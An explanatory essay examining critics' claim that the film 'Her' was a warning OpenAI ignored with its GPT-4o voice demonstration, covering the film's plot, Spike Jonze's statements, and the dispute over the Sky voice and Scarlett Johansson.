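# "Her was a warning, not a roadmap": the critics' reply to OpenAI's GPT-4o demonstration

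## The GPT-4o demonstration, Altman's post and the plot of "Her"

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, presented on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model can take in and produce text, images and speech. Most of the attention that day went to ChatGPT's new speech, which was quick and expressive and immediately reminded many listeners of "Her", Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an artificially intelligent operating system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting the film's title on the social network X. Critics replied that "Her was a warning, not a roadmap", meaning that he had mistaken a sad story for a product plan.

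### What OpenAI showed

ChatGPT could already talk before the demonstration, through a Voice Mode that dated from September 2023. One model turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third model read it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), replies took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because the second model received and produced only text, it had no access to the speaker's tone or to background noise, and it could not laugh or sing.

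OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network on text, images and sound together. It takes in speech and responds in speech, with no transcript in between. The average delay fell to 320 milliseconds and the shortest to 232, about the gap people leave in ordinary conversation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of frontiers research, gave another reason for the change in Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024), saying that with one model "the emotion doesn't get lost in this pipeline."

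The delay matters to this story because it affects how easily users can forget they are talking to a machine. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had just spent a month talking to a set of AI "friends", and the three-second wait before every answer made it hard for him to forget that he was talking to a robot. In *Artificial intelligence's 'Her' era has just arrived*, Roose (2024) thought most users of the new voice would barely notice a lag, if the demonstrations were accurate.

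The live demonstration lasted about fifteen minutes and took place in San Francisco before OpenAI employees and a large online audience. When presenters talked over the voice, it adjusted its response. They asked for a bedtime story, then for the same story with more drama, then for a robotic version. Chen asked for help with his nerves, and the voice advised him to take deep breaths. When he hyperventilated into the phone, it told him to slow down because he was "not a vacuum cleaner". The voice also sang "Happy Birthday", translated between languages, giggled at its own jokes and occasionally said "hmm". When one employee held up a sheet of paper that read "I heart ChatGPT", it answered, "That's so sweet of you!"

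OpenAI also released 16 recorded videos, which VentureBeat reviewed the same day. Several show practical uses, such as guiding a blind man around London and helping a student through a triangle problem. Others mostly show the model being charming. In one, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tells the model that the day's announcement is about it, and a female voice answers, "The announcement is about me? Well color me intrigued."

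The lines that listeners found flirtatious are fairly mild in print, and the impression came mostly from the delivery. In the main video, the assistant said, "I see you're rockin' an OpenAI hoodie, nice choice." At the end of the live event, as the presenters were trying to wrap up, it broke in with "Wow, that's quite the outfit you have on!" Jim Fan, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, called the assistant "lively and even a bit flirty". A commentary in The Japan Times called the voice "strangely seductive", while Fortune (2024) described the persona as "cloyingly over-familiar" and perhaps creepy, though a very good imitation of a person. Roose quoted a similar reaction from an OpenAI employee, who posted, "You are all gonna fall in love with it."

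### Altman's post and his blog entry

Altman's post on X was the single word "her", in lower case. The Daily Dot (2024) reported it that afternoon as a sign that some OpenAI executives were embracing the parallel with the film, and Roose wrote that it made the connection "all but official". The post could mean that the company had set out to build Samantha, the operating system in the film, or only that the result reminded Altman of her.

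In a longer blog post, *GPT-4o*, Altman highlighted free access to the model in ChatGPT and the new voice and video mode, which he called "the best computer interface I've ever used". He wrote that it "feels like AI from the movies", but didn't name a film. The post is about ease of use and doesn't mention companionship or love. Altman wrote that talking to a computer had never felt natural to him, but now it did because the response times and expressiveness had reached a human level. He looked forward to adding personalisation, access to the user's information and the ability to act on the user's behalf.

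### A demonstration, and a long wait

Only OpenAI's staff and the outside experts who tested the model for risks could try the new voice that day. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image abilities immediately and promised paying subscribers an early version of the new Voice Mode "in the coming weeks". On 25 June, the company delayed this small trial by at least a month (9to5Google, 2024).

The trial began on 30 July with a small group of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* (2024) noted that video and screen sharing would come later still. All Plus and Team subscribers began to get the voice in the week of 24 September, more than four months after the demonstration. Even then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*, people in the European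 Union, the United Kingdom and four other European countries had to wait. (OpenAI has since moved on to a third generation of voice system, GPT-Live, which Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe.)

The critics of May 2024 were responding to fifteen minutes of live demonstration and a set of videos that OpenAI had chosen, and they had no users of the new voice to point to. They did have some evidence from existing chatbots. 404 Media's *OpenAI's GPT-4o Isn't 'Her,' It's 'Metropolis'* pointed out that people were already in long and devoted relationships with them. OpenAI could not be sure what would happen either. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Axios that the company had tested the model heavily but needed to widen access "and see what weird things people do with it."

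### The film, to its end

The critics advised people to watch the film's ending, so this section recounts the whole plot. Most of the detail comes from Jonze's screenplay, *Her* (2011).

Theodore Twombly, played by Joaquin Phoenix, lives in a near-future Los Angeles and works for BeautifulHandwrittenLetters.com, writing personal letters for people who cannot find the words themselves. His marriage to Catherine has broken down, but he has not yet signed the divorce papers. He spends his evenings playing a video game and, when he cannot sleep, talking in anonymous voice chat rooms. His friend Amy, who lives in the same building, writes that she misses "the old, fun you". Other people are isolated too, and on the subway everybody murmurs into a device.

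Then he sees an advertisement for OS ONE, "the first artificially intelligent operating system", and buys it. The set-up program asks whether he is social or anti-social, whether he would like a male or female voice, and how he gets on with his mother. He starts to explain that his mother turns every conversation towards herself, and the program cuts him off. After a pause, the operating system, played by Scarlett Johansson, says hello in a warm, young voice. She calls herself Samantha, a name she has just picked from a book of 180,000 names that she read in two hundredths of a second.

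Samantha begins as a very good assistant. She cuts Theodore's several thousand old emails down to the 86 worth keeping, proofreads his letters, reminds him of a meeting and laughs at his jokes. She encourages him to go on a blind date, which ends badly when he will not commit to the woman. He and Samantha become lovers through what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Her* describes as something like telephone sex.

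Samantha persuades a young woman to stand in as her body, and the encounter disturbs Theodore so much that he withdraws from Samantha for a while. When Catherine meets him to sign the divorce papers, she is angry to learn that he is dating software. Others are more accepting. Amy, whose marriage has ended, has also grown close to an operating system, and a colleague and his girlfriend go on an outing with Theodore and Samantha as they would with any couple. Without telling Theodore, Samantha sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who accepts them as a book.

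On that outing Samantha says she is glad not to be stuck in a body that is going to die, and everyone laughs awkwardly. After that she changes faster than Theodore can follow. She introduces him to a version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts built by a group of operating systems, then asks whether he would mind if she and Watts went on talking "post-verbally". Theodore goes for a walk in the snow.

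Some time later he calls her from work and his device shows the message "Operating System Not Found". He runs out of the office in a panic, falls in the street, and is on the subway steps when she calls back. She had shut down for an upgrade that she and other operating systems wrote. He asks whether she talks to anyone else while they are talking, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment. He asks if she is in love with any of them, and she says 641. (The Daily Dot's summary said she was in love with thousands, which confuses the two numbers.) She insists that this takes nothing away from her love for him. He replies that she is either his or not his, and she tells him she is both.

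Soon afterwards Samantha tells Theodore that all the operating systems are leaving for a place she cannot explain to him. She leaves because she has outgrown him, not because a company switches her off, and nobody means him any harm. They say a tender goodbye.

Theodore knocks on Amy's door and finds that her operating system has gone as well. Jonze intercuts their climb to the roof with Theodore dictating a letter to Catherine. He apologises for the pain they caused each other and for "everything I needed you to be". The screenplay opens with him dictating an anniversary letter for a client in her eighties, who calls her husband her "friend til the end". He now uses the same phrase to Catherine and signs his own name. Then he and Amy sit on the roof, her head on his shoulder, and watch the sun come up.

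### The reply

Critics replied within hours. On X, Roose was "begging" the companies that modelled their products on "Her" to "finish the movie". Brian Barrett of Wired, whom Axios quoted the next morning, thought everyone at OpenAI should watch it again, "all the way through to the end". Donaldson (2024) made the point in the title *Wow, All Those Tech Bros Really Missed the Point of 'Her'*, and Mind Matters' *Scarlett Johansson vs. Sam Altman* (2024) carried the line "OpenAI is trying to recreate a cautionary tale". The newsletter Interconnects, in *OpenAI chases Her*, called the film "an artful warning".

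Perhaps the best evidence of how common the reply was comes from the investor and writer M.G. Siegler, who strongly disliked it. He had praised OpenAI for building "a real-life version of Samantha", then complained of the many posts he had seen that amounted to "DID YOU EVEN WATCH THE MOVIE THROUGH TO THE END?" In *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*, he treated this as a cheap shot because films are not evidence of what a technology will do.

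The sentence "Her was a warning, not a roadmap" has no known author. It is a summary of what many people wrote in those weeks, and nobody should read it as a quotation from Barrett, Roose or anyone else. As a summary it is fair, and it packs three claims into a few words:

1. "Her" is a warning.
2. OpenAI used the film as a model for its product.
3. The product brings about what the film warned of.

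These claims can be true or false independently. "Her" might be a love story with no lesson about technology, and a talking chatbot might still make lonely people dependent. Or the film might be a warning from which OpenAI took only a tone of voice. The critics also disagreed about what the danger was. Roose pointed to Theodore's heartbreak at losing Samantha. The magazine Prospect objected to the relationship itself, arguing that technology is no substitute for real people and tends to deepen alienation in the long run. Barrett had a similar worry, noting that Theodore writes to his ex-wife and sits down with his neighbour only after Samantha leaves, having put off both while he had her.

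## Is the film a warning? What the critics, the film and its director say

"Her" supports a narrower warning than most of the critics drew from it, and Jonze denied that he had meant the film as a comment on technology. The critics also disagreed about what it warns against. Some of their complaints don't depend on the film having a lesson about machines.

### What the critics objected to

Roose found Samantha an odd model for a chatbot because the film is "hardly a utopian picture" of AI companionship and she breaks Theodore's heart at the end. He mentioned a "cautionary message" but didn't say what it was, and most of his column is admiring. But love affairs between people end in heartbreak too, so a viewer who concludes that Theodore should have kept away from Samantha should conclude the same about Catherine.

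Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued that the technology is dangerous because it is attractive. People crave intelligence, attention and positive feedback, he said, and engineers have struggled to produce these artificially, especially all together. He thought a partner who offers them at all hours would unsettle people's sense of who they are. Lambert objected to the mood of the launch as much as to the product. He said that OpenAI, once cautious, had "blissfully recreated" the technology in the film, and that "we" were all marching towards it "with no shadow of regret".

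A New York Times critic compared the demonstration with the film most closely, in an essay that also ran in The Star as *What we lose when ChatGPT sounds like Scarlett Johansson* (2024). When Theodore first meets Samantha, she is steady, predictable and eager to please, and the critic thought GPT-4o sounded much the same. It giggled that it "got too excited" after trying to solve an equation it had not yet seen. When a presenter credited it with his good mood, it told him to stop because he was making it blush. But Samantha later develops wants of her own and stops arranging her life around Theodore, whereas a profitable assistant will never complain that its user forgot its birthday. Murati had promised to "reduce friction" between people and ChatGPT, and the critic suspected that friction is part of what keeps people human.

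On this account, OpenAI copied the first half hour of the film and left out the rest. The objection is good, but it doesn't make "Her" a warning against loving a machine. The same critic calls the relationship brief and beautiful and writes that it "healed his wounds".

Donaldson is also more ambivalent than her title. She accuses OpenAI's leaders of having learned from the film only that lonely men would like a flirty female voice, but she doesn't read the film as simply anti-technology. She writes that AI in the film has freed people for creative work, and that Theodore's bond with Samantha is real enough to show him how petulant he had been as a husband. She takes her moral from the operating systems' departure, arguing that a machine clever enough to replace human love would soon find humans too dull to stay with. That may be true of some future machine, but GPT-4o could not get bored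 or leave.

Barrett made the strongest causal claim, writing in Wired that Theodore's letter and sunrise were "deferred because of an enabling AI" (quoted by Siegler). In Artnet News' *Big Tech Is Using Art as a Dystopian Honeypot*, the art critic Ben Davis endorsed Barrett's plea to watch the whole film, though he thought the film was "not really dystopian, per se". He said viewers could take it as a caution about how easily people think software has a human mind because it imitates human expression.

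The complaint that people would miss the film's point is older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Troy Jollimore (2015), in *This Endless Space between the Words*, ended by wondering how many viewers had mistaken the film's critique of life without bodies or other people for an advertisement for such a life. His case against Theodore's romance begins with the claim that, in love, people want to actually be cared for, not just to feel that they are. Theodore cannot find out whether Samantha feels anything.

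Jollimore then discusses the scene in which Samantha admits to loving 641 others. She argues that a heart expands as it loves, so Theodore loses nothing. Jollimore sides with Theodore, because lovers want a large share of each other's attention as well as enough of it. Jollimore points out that few people who want a faithful partner would settle for one whose superhuman sex drive could satisfy them and many others. Samantha has also read all of Theodore's emails, while he knows almost nothing about her life.

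Most of this is Jollimore's own argument about human–computer love. It is a good argument, but he offers less evidence that Jonze shared it, and he admits that the early scenes seem to tempt the audience to accept the couple. The film critic Ignatiy Vishnevetsky, in *Person to Person*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same scenes. He thought the film presents their love as real throughout. In his view the relationship fails because Samantha can love Theodore fully with less than one per cent of herself, and he needs all of her.

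### Siegler's reply

Siegler thought the whole exercise was silly, because whatever the film teaches "holds absolutely no relevance in reality". He accepted that science fiction can inspire inventors, and gave the example of Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose immersive home videos resemble the ones Tom Cruise's character watches of his abducted son in "Minority Report". Nobody thinks Apple failed to learn a lesson from that film. He also argued that the "entire point" of the ending of "Her" is an apology from Jonze to his former wife, the director Sofia Coppola.

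He is right that the plot is no evidence about chatbots. Jonze decided that Samantha would leave and that Theodore would then write his letter, so the order of events can't show what a real chatbot does to its user. Finding that out requires studying users. But a story can warn people about a danger without proving it exists. It can describe a danger that few have thought about, and people can then look for it.

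Siegler's rule also applies to the happy parts of the film. Theodore's delight in talking to Samantha is as fictional as his grief, so the film is no better evidence that people will enjoy a talking computer than that one will hurt them. Siegler anticipates this objection, answers "Maybe", and then defends the film as inspiration. Few would dispute that films inspire. A researcher writing in The Conversation's *ChatGPT and the movie Her are just the latest example* studies how fiction and invention influence each other, and a critic in PopMatters' *In Love with 'Her' Hallucination in Our Era of Rising AI* (2025) judged the film "far more influential than predictive". But when a designer borrows something from a story, it is fair to ask what role it plays there. The home videos are a detail in "Minority Report", which is about arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed, whereas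 a lonely man's attachment to a voice is the subject of "Her".

The apology theory has some support. Coppola's "Lost in Translation" came out in 2003, the year of the divorce, and Siegler finds digs at Jonze in it. Vishnevetsky thought that Catherine "seems to be a stand-in" for Coppola. Coppola evidently suspected the same. Far Out's *Sofia Coppola explains why she refused to watch Spike Jonze movie 'Her'* reports that she had never seen the film and wasn't sure she wanted to see "Rooney Mara as me". When Little White Lies asked Jonze in 2014 what the film was about, he replied that an honest answer would be too personal, which is consistent with an apology but also with many other explanations.

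The casting supports the theory less than Siegler suggests. Siegler thinks the presence of Johansson, who had starred in "Lost in Translation", makes the apology plain. But she can't have been part of the original design, because Jonze shot "Her" with Samantha Morton speaking into Phoenix's ear from a separate room, and replaced Morton with Johansson only during editing.

The idea for the film began with a chatbot, not with the marriage. Jonze told Little White Lies that he insulted an online chatbot, possibly one called Alicebot, and felt a buzz of excitement for about twenty seconds when it answered back. A couple of years later he returned to the idea and saw that it could become a film about a relationship. Since the film grew out of both a machine and a relationship, the letter can be both an apology to Coppola and the last step in Theodore's story with Samantha. Even if Siegler is right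 about the apology, a viewer can still ask why Theodore can make it only then.

### What Jonze said in 2013 and 2014

Jonze described the film in much the same way before and after its release. In August 2013 he said in FilmLinc Daily's *Spike Jonze on "Her" Femininity and His Vision of the Future* (2013) that it had plenty of high-concept ideas but was "at its heart" about a relationship. That December he told NPR, in an interview carried by GBH (2013), that he had no simple answer about technology and was trying to ask the questions through the film. He also said that the need for intimacy, and whatever in people gets in its way, had "probably existed as long as we've existed".

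Jonze's firmest denial came in 2014, when Emily Maitlis of the BBC's Newsnight introduced the film's subject as "falling in love with your software". He called technology and society the film's setting and said, "It's not a commentary on that." He then asked her repeatedly whether the film had moved her. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* partly took his side but found it a little naive to insist that such a film contained no comment on technology. The A.V. Club's *Watch Spike Jonze have a tense interview with a BBC reporter* reported that Maitlis afterwards called the film a "sad, male fetish fantasy" about a bodiless woman who does a man's bidding.

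Jonze had been less absolute when the director Nicole Holofcener questioned him in Interview's *Spike Jonze*. He agreed that the film "definitely has a lot of ideas about technology", including how it helps people connect or fail to. She asked whether such advances had made the world better or worse, and said she gathered he had strong feelings about it. He replied that his feelings were contradictory, and that her impression might have more to do with her own reaction to the film. He also told SBS (2014) that he had followed the screenwriter Charlie Kaufman's method of putting everything he was thinking at the time into a script, including the contradictions.

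If a warning is something a person gives on purpose, Jonze's denial is strong evidence that "Her" isn't one, because he knows best what he intended. He made his statements a decade before the argument over GPT-4o, so he had no side to take in it. He was, however, promoting a love story during awards season, which may have given him a reason to play down the science fiction. He also has no special authority over what viewers can reasonably conclude from the finished film, including its scenes of commuters murmuring into their devices, even if he calls them a setting.

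The director, Spike Jonze, told NPR he was happy that some people found the film romantic and others found it sad, creepy or hopeful. Reviewers disagreed about it too. The BFI (2014) published a description of it as "an unapologetic modern love story", while a writer for Vice saw "the death of human love masked as a love story". Reverse Shot's *You're the Ones and Zeros for Me* praised the film for taking seriously the fear that life through screens cuts people off from their bodies. In *Moving "Past Matter"*, the scholar Hilary Bergen (2014) thought that attachment to the body was the mistake, and found a kind of freedom in technology's lack of limits. A 2025 essay in Film Stories compared the film to an inkblot test, because viewers see in it the opinion of AI they already held.

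### What he said about chatbots in 2026

In June 2026, Jonze spoke at a New York conference run by the coding company Replit. According to Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design*, he described feeling awkward when people complimented him on Samantha's "incredible user interface". He had wanted the audience to feel that she had autonomy, so he thought today's chatbots resembled her only "on the surface". He called AIs that pretend to be human "manipulative", and said children should grow up knowing that a chatbot may be seductive and very useful but is still a pattern-recognition system.

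Jonze was warning about real chatbots, and he based the warning on how they differ from Samantha. That helps the critics' case against the product but weakens their use of the film. If Samantha has a will of her own, Theodore's love for her is a poor guide to what happens when someone loves a program without one.

One scene does deal with the pretence that Jonze complained about on stage in 2026. After the failed evening with the human stand-in, Theodore asks Samantha why she sighs when she speaks. She supposes it is an affectation, perhaps picked up from him. He tells her that people sigh because they need oxygen, and that she is not a person. Theodore's complaint is close to Jonze's, and it applies equally well to GPT-4o's giggles and its "hmm".

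### Did Samantha help Theodore or hold him back?

Of the critics' claims, Barrett's claim that Samantha delayed Theodore's recovery would most clearly make "Her" a warning about AI companions, because it makes the companion the cause of the harm. Other critics have read the film similarly. *Spike Jonze's Her and the Essence of Intimacy*, in Bright Lights Film Journal, argues that Theodore "cannot live to his full potential" while the couple stay together. A critic at Fandor sided with Catherine in the lunch scene where she learns about Samantha, and accused Theodore of cowardice for choosing a consciousness that exists to serve him and never has a reason to say "not now". Catherine herself accuses him of always having wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real.

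In *Becoming Human*, Jessica Gross (2014) argued the reverse. She called the operating systems a "practice space", where people who can't yet manage closeness learn how. As Theodore listens to Samantha imagine having a body, he gets better at imagining the inner lives of the strangers he passes. After his disastrous blind date, Samantha draws him out much as a therapist would. When they part, he tells her that he has never loved anyone as he loves her, and she answers, "Now we know how." He had shut himself away after his marriage failed, but this time he knocks on Amy's door.

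The plot fits Gross's reading better, at least until the last act. Theodore starts facing his human relationships while he is still with Samantha. He signs the divorce papers he has been avoiding for months, tells Catherine about Samantha in person, goes on an outing with another couple and keeps up his friendship with Amy. His letter to Catherine and the rooftop scene with Amy come after Samantha leaves, but that doesn't show she had been preventing them. Barrett's reading assumes Theodore would have recovered sooner without Samantha, but in the opening scenes he plays video games alone and looks for strangers in chat rooms at night.

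Gross's reading is also incomplete. Theodore writes his letter after losing Samantha, and if she had remained as obliging as she was in her first week, he might have been content never to write it. Fandor's complaint about a consciousness that exists to serve him fits the early Samantha but not the later one, who makes her own friends, rewrites her own software and leaves. She seems to do Theodore good partly because she doesn't stay the product he bought. The New York Times critic makes the same point, and it agrees with Jonze's remark about autonomy. The critics' best argument from the film is therefore that a company copying only the agreeable Samantha would leave out much of what helped Theodore.

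Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* (2025) goes further and treats Samantha as a standard that real products don't meet. She never has to manipulate Theodore into staying, and no company would sell a companion that let its customers go so gracefully. The comparison is a little generous to her, since she doesn't mention her 8,316 other conversations until he asks. But a viewer who accepts the comparison will think OpenAI should have followed the film more closely.

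### A warning or a sad ending

To warn people is to tell them that something they could avoid may harm them, and a sad ending shows only the harm. Most of the sadness in "Her" doesn't depend on Samantha being software. If she were a woman in another country whom Theodore knew only by telephone, she could still outgrow him, fall for somebody else and say a tender goodbye, and the heartbreak that troubled Roose would be just as bad.

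The commuters would still be there as well. Jonze told Little White Lies that he wanted a warm, pleasant world because loneliness hurts more in a place where "you should be happy", and the commuters are among the eeriest things in the film. But they are already murmuring into their devices before Theodore sees the advertisement for OS ONE. Their behaviour may be a reason to worry about devices in general, but the film gives no reason to blame AI companions for it.

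Some of the film's events depend on Samantha being software. A woman on the telephone could not hold thousands of conversations at once, or vanish in the middle of a working day and leave an error message while she upgraded herself. Amy also loses her closest confidante at the same time as Theodore loses his, because all the operating systems leave. These events do support a warning that people who rely on such a companion rely on something that can change or disappear without their consent, and for all its users at once. That danger doesn't depend on Samantha having a mind, so it remains even if Jonze is right that chatbots are nothing like her.

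## Did OpenAI use the film as a model? Altman's statements, the Sky voice and the Torment Nexus

OpenAI borrowed the film's idea of how people would use a computer, and Altman said so publicly months before the demonstration. The evidence that the company copied Scarlett Johansson's voice is much weaker than many later accounts imply, and there is very little evidence that anyone at OpenAI took Theodore's love affair as a goal. Critics often treated these accusations as one, though borrowing an interface doesn't require copying a voice, and neither requires wanting customers to fall in love.

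### What Altman praised in 2023

At Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference in September 2023, the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked Altman for his favourite science fiction film, and Altman chose "Her". According to BGR, he called the film's "whole interaction model" prophetic, meaning that people would use AI by talking to it, and said it had "more than a little bit inspired us". He added that most films portrayed AI as "robots shooting us or something", whereas in "Her" everyone had a personal agent that tried to help. Film Stories also quotes him as saying that the film "got something deeply right on the interface".

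Altman admitted that the film had influenced OpenAI, but only vaguely. He was answering a light question on a stage, and he didn't say which of OpenAI's decisions it had affected. "Prophetic" is also hard to reconcile with "inspired", because if Jonze correctly predicted how people would use AI, they might well have used it that way without him.

Altman's answer also leaves out the film's story, including Theodore's loneliness and the ending. Although a critic could fairly say that this omission is the whole complaint, it is hard to accuse him of adopting a plot he doesn't mention.

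Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* that Altman had also told him OpenAI would not pursue AI tools that doubled as romantic companions. Newton found the "aggressive flirting" of the GPT-4o demonstration unsettling and thought it seemed to contradict what Altman had said.

OpenAI's staff had prepared for users who wanted romance. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behavior, told The Washington Post that she had worked on ChatGPT's personality with a film director OpenAI had hired to help. If a user asked the chatbot to be their girlfriend, she wanted it to set clear boundaries but let them down gently. The director helped write an answer in which ChatGPT asks the user to "consider me a cheerleader not a participant".

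A company that scripts a polite refusal has at least considered the plot of "Her" and decided not to follow it. But the refusal doesn't settle much about the product, because a voice can turn down a proposal and still encourage one by the way it speaks. When NPR asked about the flirting, Murati said the model's behaviour was "not preset" and depended on how people spoke to it. That explains the blushing, but it doesn't explain as well why the model remarked on a presenter's outfit unprompted.

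### Johansson's account and OpenAI's

On 20 May 2024, a week after the demonstration, Johansson released a statement about Sky, the ChatGPT voice that OpenAI had used in it. She said that Altman had offered her the job of voicing ChatGPT the previous September, telling her that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and that people would find her voice comforting. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before the demonstration, she said, he asked her agent whether she would reconsider, but OpenAI released the product before they could talk. She was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice so similar to hers that close friends couldn't tell the difference.

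Scarlett Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters asking OpenAI exactly how it had made the Sky voice. Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, quoted her saying the company then "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down.

OpenAI gave its own dated account in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024):

- 10 May 2023: casting directors working for OpenAI call for actors and receive more than 400 submissions in under a week.
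- June and July 2023: the five chosen actors record their voices in San Francisco.
- 11 September 2023: Altman talks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declines a week later through her agent.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI releases the five voices, Sky among them.
- 10 May 2024: Altman contacts Johansson's team again and asks whether she might join as a future additional voice.
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI presents GPT-4o.
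- 19 May 2024: OpenAI pauses Sky, having been in talks with Johansson's team since 15 May.

Johansson's and OpenAI's accounts mostly agree, but they differ by a day on when Altman approached her the second time. They also differ on the job. Johansson understood that she would be the voice of the system, while OpenAI says she would have been one of six voices. OpenAI does not look candid, though, because it first published its account on 19 May and added Altman's approaches to Johansson only on 22 May, after she had made them public.

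The important disagreement is about intention. Altman said that Sky "was never intended to resemble" Scarlett Johansson's voice and that OpenAI had cast the actor before any contact with Johansson. The Washington Post checked the claim about timing in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran, as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flier called for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, but didn't request a Johansson soundalike. The actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or "Her" to her client, and that the name Sky was meant to suggest a cool, airy sound.

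A sceptic can discount the documents OpenAI supplied, and also the agent's account, because OpenAI was paying the agent's client. The audio is stronger evidence. The Post's reporter listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If that is right, OpenAI had no need to build Sky from clips of "Her", as some people online speculated it had, or to ask anyone for an impression.

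The dates rule out the simplest version of the accusation, that OpenAI went looking for a substitute after Johansson refused. But "Her" had been out since 2013, and someone choosing among 400 voices in May 2023 could have preferred the one that sounded like Samantha without writing the name down. Jang said that Murati alone made the decisions about the voices, to protect the choices of the director and the casting office, and that Altman was travelling for much of the process. Murati said she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison. NPR looked into the matter in a story carried by Michigan Public, *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), but did not establish whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration to the team that led the casting.

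Defenders on both sides also mostly overlooked a gap in the evidence. The casting records cover 2023, when Sky read out text written by another model. The giggling, teasing Sky of May 2024 ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the actors did additional work for the new model's voice. The casting call doesn't show how the company directed that work or whether anyone had the film in mind.

### How alike the voices were

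At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to measure how similar Sky, as heard in the GPT-4o demonstrations, was to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were. Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices often scored higher than hers.

Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch than Johansson's, less breathy and more expressive, even compared with her performance in "Her". The estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) was identical for both voices. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reported that a synthetic media expert found no match either.

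The art critic Ben Davis, writing in Artnet News, misread the Arizona figure as a "98 percent match". The 98% is Johansson's rank among actresses for similarity to Sky, and it doesn't measure how closely the two voices match. In a field of 600, about a dozen women could sound at least as much like Sky as she does. Listeners who heard a resemblance were right, but a casting director might also get one this close by asking for a warm, husky voice and choosing well.

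Davis thought it would be almost more telling if OpenAI had avoided an exact clone, because the company would then have taken what was appealing in Johansson's performance and changed it just enough that she couldn't claim it. That could be true, but by this reasoning both a close match and a looser one are evidence of copying, so no result of a voice comparison could count in OpenAI's favour.

### Two mistakes that have lasted

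Sky had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months by May 2024, when the way it talked changed. Many people believe the voice itself was new then, and Johansson's statement encouraged this by calling it OpenAI's "newest system". An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had announced in November 2023 that Voice Mode would become free to everyone with the mobile app. Newton wrote that users had noticed Sky's likeness to Johansson when the voices first appeared.

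The mistake makes OpenAI look worse because it puts the making of Sky after Johansson's refusal. OpenAI released Sky about a week after she refused, but it had finished the recording sessions in July. Film Stories gives May 2024 as the release date, and Fortune (2026) described an "imitation" that Altman deployed that month after Johansson had rebuffed him. In August 2026, TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo* (2026) still called the voice an impersonation. When Altman ignored the documentary maker Adam Bhala Lough's requests for an interview, Lough commissioned a deepfake of him and told Fortune that the Johansson affair had given him licence: "Like he did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him."

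The other mistake is the claim that Johansson sued. Rizwan Virk, the researcher who wrote about the case for The Conversation, said that she "ended up suing OpenAI". Her lawyers sent the two letters to ask for information, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). OpenAI withdrew Sky, and there is no sign that she ever filed a suit.

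Johansson might have had a legal case. Mitch Glazier, head of the American record industry's trade association, compared her position with that of Bette Midler, who turned down a Ford advertisement in the 1980s and then heard an impersonator in it. Midler won on appeal. The comparison is weakened by the order of events, since Ford hired its singer after Midler refused and told her to imitate Midler, whereas OpenAI had hired its actor before it asked Johansson. But Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain Altman's one-word post, and why he was still pursuing Johansson just before the launch if nobody wanted a voice like hers.

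Humphrey's question is also the best one to ask about the film. Whether or not Sky was modelled on Scarlett Johansson, nobody disputes that Altman tried twice to hire her, the actor who played Samantha. He could have found other warm voices, so he presumably wanted hers because of what people associated with it. He told Johansson that she would comfort people who were uneasy about AI. He wanted some of the affection that audiences already felt for Samantha, which goes further than borrowing an interface.

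### Hao's reporting

The strongest claim about the film's role at OpenAI comes from Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered AI since 2018. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao's book "Empire of AI" draws on interviews with the company's leaders and staff. In June 2025 Hao said that Altman was "deeply obsessed" with "Her" and had held it up throughout OpenAI's history as "the thing that OpenAI should be building".

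If Hao is right, Altman was not just being polite to his host at Dreamforce, and his post on the day of the demonstration was the latest in a long series of references to the film. But Hao was condensing years of conversation, and "the thing" could mean Samantha's usefulness, her charm or her relationship with Theodore. Hao's explanation for the references suggests usefulness. She said that OpenAI's leaders use popular culture to give a shape to artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that the company exists to build, because it has no agreed definition. On that account, "Her" is a convenient picture of a computer that understands whatever anyone tells it.

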